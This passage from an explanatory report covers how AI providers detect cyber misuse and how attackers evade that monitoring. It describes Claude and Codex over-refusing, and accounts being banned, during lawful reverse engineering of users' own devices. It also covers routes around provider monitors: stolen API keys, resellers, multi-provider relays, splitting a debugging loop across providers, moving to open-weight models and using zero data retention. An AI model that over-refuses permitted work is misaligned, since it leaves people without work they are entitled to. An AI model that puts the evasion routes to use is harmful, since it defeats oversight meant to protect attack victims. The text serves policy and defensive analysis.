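That improvement depends on verified customers being honest. OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and keeps its other safeguards in place. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can detect bad actors inside the programme. By default, a person may review automated flags. Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working, are forbidden at every level. So is extortion, which means GTG-2002 would have broken the rules even with full approval.

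Some lawful users can't join these access programmes. OpenAI turns away applicants under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so a school student practising for a contest has to work with the ordinary safeguards. At Anthropic, an independent researcher can't apply for the level that covers exploit development. Anthropic also considers the legal environment an organisation works in and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These conditions reduce the risk that dangerous capabilities reach the wrong people, but they have little to do with whether a particular debugging session is lawful.

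### Complaints and appeals

In April 2026, security researchers complained that Claude Code had begun blocking work it had accepted a few days earlier. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Tim Becker got the same error each time he tried to resume one of several exploit-development sessions. Blocking a resumed session is especially disruptive because the researcher already has a half-working exploit, and the model has read the history of failed attempts. Two months later, an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026) said the protections on Claude Fable were so aggressive that security specialists had joked about them on launch day.

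A researcher writing in AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved through verification the same afternoon. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

More complaints followed in October and November, this time from people examining devices they owned. Many used Reverse Engineer Anything, a tool that connects Claude Code and Codex to programs for taking software apart. Koebler (2026) collected their reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that Claude Code users met refusals when they asked it to decompile software, and that some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse".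 Their transcripts would have had much in common with those of GTG-10007, whose agents made thousands of calls to a decompiler before writing any exploit.

One of the banned Codex users was a security researcher known as log4j. OpenAI closed the account on 23 October, about two days after log4j posted about gaining full control of their own Samsung television. The researcher said they had only reverse-engineered software on their own machine and had never used OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI's email named the category of violation but not the activity, and by 28 October the company had not confirmed what triggered the ban, Kiến Thức reported.

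According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied publicly to the complaints, writing that Codex allows reverse engineering, that users should not lose accounts just for doing it, and that the blocks were largely accidental and OpenAI was fixing them. His reply is good evidence that OpenAI had banned some people wrongly, but it doesn't establish what log4j had done, because only OpenAI has the full record.

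Koebler's report contained no comment from Anthropic. Around the same time, an Anthropic employee confirmed a different restriction, which steers Opus 5.5 away from copying existing video games. Some refusals that users blamed on cybersecurity rules may therefore have been about copyright. Tom's Hardware also mentions a Claude user whose account Anthropic had allegedly suspended and then restored.

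Such brief notices make appeals difficult, because a customer who doesn't know which session raised the alarm can't tell whether to send a client's contract, a course timetable or proof of owning a television. CafeF found one user who said OpenAI had rejected their appeal with a form letter in under an hour, and another who said they had got their account back about 20 minutes after appealing several times. Neither claim has been verified. Anthropic has a form for members of its verification programme to report suspected false alarms, and its staff review the specific block.

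At OpenAI, support staff can look into a blocked request that is clearly defensive, but they can't overturn a failed identity check or explain it. In one verification mistake, the company removed access from some individual Blue members because of a technical error. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

Neither company appears to have published how many bans it reverses. That number would show whether mistaken bans are isolated or happen regularly, although it would not give the false-positive rate, since many wrongly banned users never appeal and some guilty ones do.

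Some specialists are already turning to alternatives. Matt Brown, a security consultant who has run into similar restrictions, said they made him more inclined to invest in his own hardware and other models. He used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

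## Activity the provider cannot see or credits to the wrong customer

A provider can no longer see the activity of a security specialist or attacker who switches to a downloaded model. Attackers who stay with hosted models can also be hard to trace, because they may use a stolen key, buy access through a reseller or split the work among several providers.

### Stolen keys

Anthropic reported a month-long campaign that ran entirely on other people's API keys. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist tracked as GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for keys their owners had left inside and checked which still worked. Another program spread the hacktivist's requests over the working keys, so the requests mixed with the owners'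 traffic.

The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid login. The hacktivist built a test copy and debugged the exploit in the same session, and it later worked on at least four victims' websites. Anthropic tracked 42 targets. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them and took an estimated 12 to 26 GB of database copies, including records of party members and donors. Some of this material went into a dark-web search service where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted political movement.

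That session should have contained the laboratory, the failed attempts and the test for success, which is about as complete a record of a debugging loop as a provider can expect. The stolen key would not have hidden the loop from a monitor that read the session. Anthropic did not say whether a monitor flagged the session or how the company found the campaign.

The account's email address, payment details and history, however, belonged to a customer who had done nothing wrong. A long-standing company address makes misuse seem less likely, so a provider that relied on account data might have trusted the hacktivist more than an ordinary new customer. If the key belonged to a verified penetration-testing firm, even a session full of exploit code would look normal.

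The hacktivist's program could also change keys between requests, which would make one session look like requests from unrelated customers. But if a coding agent sent the requests, each would still contain earlier attempts, so a monitor that read the whole request could follow the loop even though the account records wouldn't link the requests.

A sudden change in a customer's usage may reveal that its key has been stolen, and the kind of request is a much better clue than the number. Suppose a shop uses its key for a support chatbot that sends 20,000 short requests a day, all in German and without tools, and a thief adds 200. The total rises by only 1%, which is easy to miss. But the added requests are in French, call tools, contain exploit code and come from a new network address, unlike anything the shop has sent before. The kind of request is a less useful clue if the customer is a software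 company whose programmers already use coding agents. A lawful customer launching a new product can also cause an equally sudden change.

The provider can check whether a key was stolen by asking the account owner, who has good reason to help. If the owner doesn't recognise the requests, the provider can cancel the key and issue a new one. Banning the account would punish the victim, and the thief could still use the other stolen keys.

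According to Anthropic, stolen AI credentials give attackers something to sell, computing that someone else pays for, and cover for their activity. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations and keep developing a website that sold stolen payment-card records.

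GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the vendor's keys for several providers. It then used those keys to continue attacking the vendor. An investigator who looked only at the vendor's account could have mistaken the attack for the vendor testing its own systems. GTG-50020 went on to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days in an unsuccessful attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic said the keys came from its customers' systems and that the attackers had not compromised Anthropic's own systems.

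### Resellers and pooled accounts

A reseller collects accounts, often fraudulently, and sells access to them, including to people in countries where the provider offers no service. The provider receives the requests without knowing who wrote them. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

One person's work may therefore be spread over many accounts that each contain many people's work. If a reseller assigns each session at random to one of 200 accounts, and a malware author has ten sessions, there is about an 80% chance that no two of them use the same account. In that case, a monitor that keeps one record per account would have the author's sessions split across ten records, each mixed with other people's sessions.

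Attackers can also pool accounts themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed UNC5673, a China-linked group that targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, using a relay that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google warned that such tools can hide individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring, but said providers can look for the network infrastructure behind them. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale.

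These methods are better at finding the reseller than the one customer who is debugging malware. Banning the whole network stops that customer along with everyone else, but perhaps only briefly. After Anthropic banned one research platform that had reached Claude through relays and resellers in May 2026, its operator regained access within days.

Some resellers don't supply the model they advertise. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold discounted access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic would have had no record of any malware debugging done through this service, and a customer's stolen account might later have contained other people's sessions.

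People can also use a hosted model without knowing it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

Criminals also advertise accounts from the verification programmes for defenders. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a seller who first asked $140 for such an account and later up to $600. If the accounts were real, a provider would see the buyer's exploit work under a defender's name and have little reason to question it. ReliaQuest could not fully verify the seller's claims, and Rapid7 (2026) describes the criminal AI market as volatile and full of hype, with some sellers repackaging public models at inflated prices.

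### Work divided between providers

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the attackers it banned increasingly seemed to be using more than one company's models. For example, the Chinese-language users who had debugged their tools with ChatGPT also asked it how to automate more of their work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether they did.

How much each provider misses depends on when the user switches. In the earlier example of a 200-line program, the first four versions failed. If the user changes provider after version 3, the first company sees two reported failures and nothing more, while the second sees a nearly finished program that needs two small corrections. If the user instead alternates after every failure, each company receives two of the four failure reports. But the user has to paste in the other model's latest version each time, so one company ends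 up with all five versions and the other with four. Both could still detect that the revisions were converging.

Information sharing between providers has helped connect campaigns. OpenAI said that Anthropic's reporting enabled it to link an influence operation to someone OpenAI had banned the year before. Anthropic gave other AI developers details of a network of fake dating apps that had used those developers' models for pictures and suggested replies. In both cases, the information came from a completed investigation, so it could support attribution and further bans but would have arrived too late to stop a debugging loop.

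To follow a debugging loop across providers while it is running, the providers would have to share something that identifies the code. A hash would stop matching after the next edit, and fingerprinting every program for similarity would mean processing customers' unreleased software as well as malware.

Sharing every automatic flag would also spread mistakes. If nearly all flags are wrong, as in the earlier example, the second company would receive mostly false accusations. Sharing only confirmed cases is much safer, although they arrive later.

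The attacker's computer may hold a fuller record than any provider does. For *Keep going bro, you've got this*, security researchers at Cisco Talos collected prompt logs that hosted coding tools had left on the machines where attackers used them. If investigators can find such a machine and get access to it, they may be able to reconstruct work that involved several models.

### Moving to open-weight models

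An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. A debugging loop can then run entirely on the user's own machine, where no provider can see the errors or close an account. If a hosting company runs the model instead, that company can still monitor the requests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, tested the models on 70 short tasks, including reverse engineering and exploiting vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months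 earlier.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network where a full attack took 32 steps. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it tested the models on fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders.

The estimate in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI said its result could not predict whether open models would repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a British and American government evaluation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the newest closed models. Kimi K3 still outperformed GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier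 US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards did not block exploit development. GLM 5.3 has come out since AISI's test, so the July estimate may already be out of date.

A delay of a few months may hardly matter for routine debugging, because a model that could fix a crash in February can still fix it in June. Lawfare similarly argues that someone could automate ordinary hacking with Qwen 3.6 on their own computer. Cost is another attraction. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

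BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* gives some evidence against this view. The security company tested popular "uncensored" models, which comply with requests that other models refuse, and none produced a ready-to-use tool. Even the best scripts had important parts that failed or only partly worked. However, most programs start out broken, so it matters more whether the same models could repair them over several attempts.

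Evidence that criminals are switching to uncensored open-weight models comes mainly from companies that sell security products. ReliaQuest's June 2026 press release, *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to detect*, announced that criminal preference "has shifted" towards these models. In the research behind it, ReliaQuest wrote more cautiously that the preference "appears to be shifting". The research quoted forum users who complained about restrictions on hosted models, but did not count how many people had switched. ReliaQuest sells an AI security platform, so it has a commercial interest in how companies view AI-assisted crime.

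Two other security companies found similar interest. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes forum users of all skill levels exploring models on their own machines to avoid moderation and bans. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* states that individual attackers increasingly ran automated tools locally in the first half of 2026.

Many attackers still use hosted models. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw both government-backed groups and criminals using commercial ones. The logs that Cisco Talos collected also came from hosted tools, although they included one person who abandoned a restricted model and finished the task with an uncensored one. Both sources are more likely to find hosted use, since Google can observe activity on Gemini and the Talos researchers looked for files that cloud-based tools leave behind,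 so neither gives a reliable estimate of how many attackers have switched away from hosted models. If OpenAI or Anthropic began to find fewer malware developers, it would be hard to know whether those people had stopped or changed models.

### When the provider stores nothing

Sometimes a provider can't review a debugging loop that ran on its own servers because it has agreed not to store the content, an arrangement called zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Customers need OpenAI's approval and are responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules.

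Anthropic offers a similar zero-data-retention arrangement to some approved business customers, with exceptions for legal requirements and misuse, but it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It can also keep these customers' Claude Code sessions for up to two years, its usual limit, if they are flagged for policy violations, according to *Zero data retention*. *API and data retention* says the arrangement does not cover Anthropic's hosted code-execution feature, where the provider can observe a debugging loop most directly.

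Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also required data retention for its Mythos-class models, even for organisations that otherwise have zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the period as 30 days for business customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Several checks still work when the provider stores no prompts or replies:

| Check | What remains possible |
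|---|---|
| **Refusal by the model** | Works as usual |
| **Scoring the current request** | Works, and includes any earlier attempts that the client sends again |
| **Adding up an account's scores** | Works if the provider keeps the scores |
| **Comparing code between sessions** | Impossible once the earlier code is gone |
| **Human review** | Limited to content that an exception allows the provider to keep |

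A monitor can follow a debugging loop that stays in one conversation. If a developer starts a new conversation for every change, as the ScopeCreep developer did, the provider might keep a series of suspicion scores but not the code that would show they concern the same program.

OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in August 2026, when it said that its existing checks for zero-retention customers apply to each interaction separately. It previewed a system, Private Safety Processing, that looks for patterns across related interactions. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls or under encryption keys the customer holds, and OpenAI receives only limited safety signals. OpenAI could learn from such a signal that a series of requests looks dangerous, but it might need the customer to provide the code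 and proof of permission to distinguish a penetration test from an attack, and a malicious customer would have no reason to cooperate.

Anthropic has described people using zero data retention to hide biology work. The research platform that returned within days of its ban had sent scientists' requests through a zero-retention service, while its developers used Claude through resellers. Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that it needs to retain some data to identify misuse. It reported no comparable case of malware debugging, which could mean that there were none or that missing records made them harder to find.
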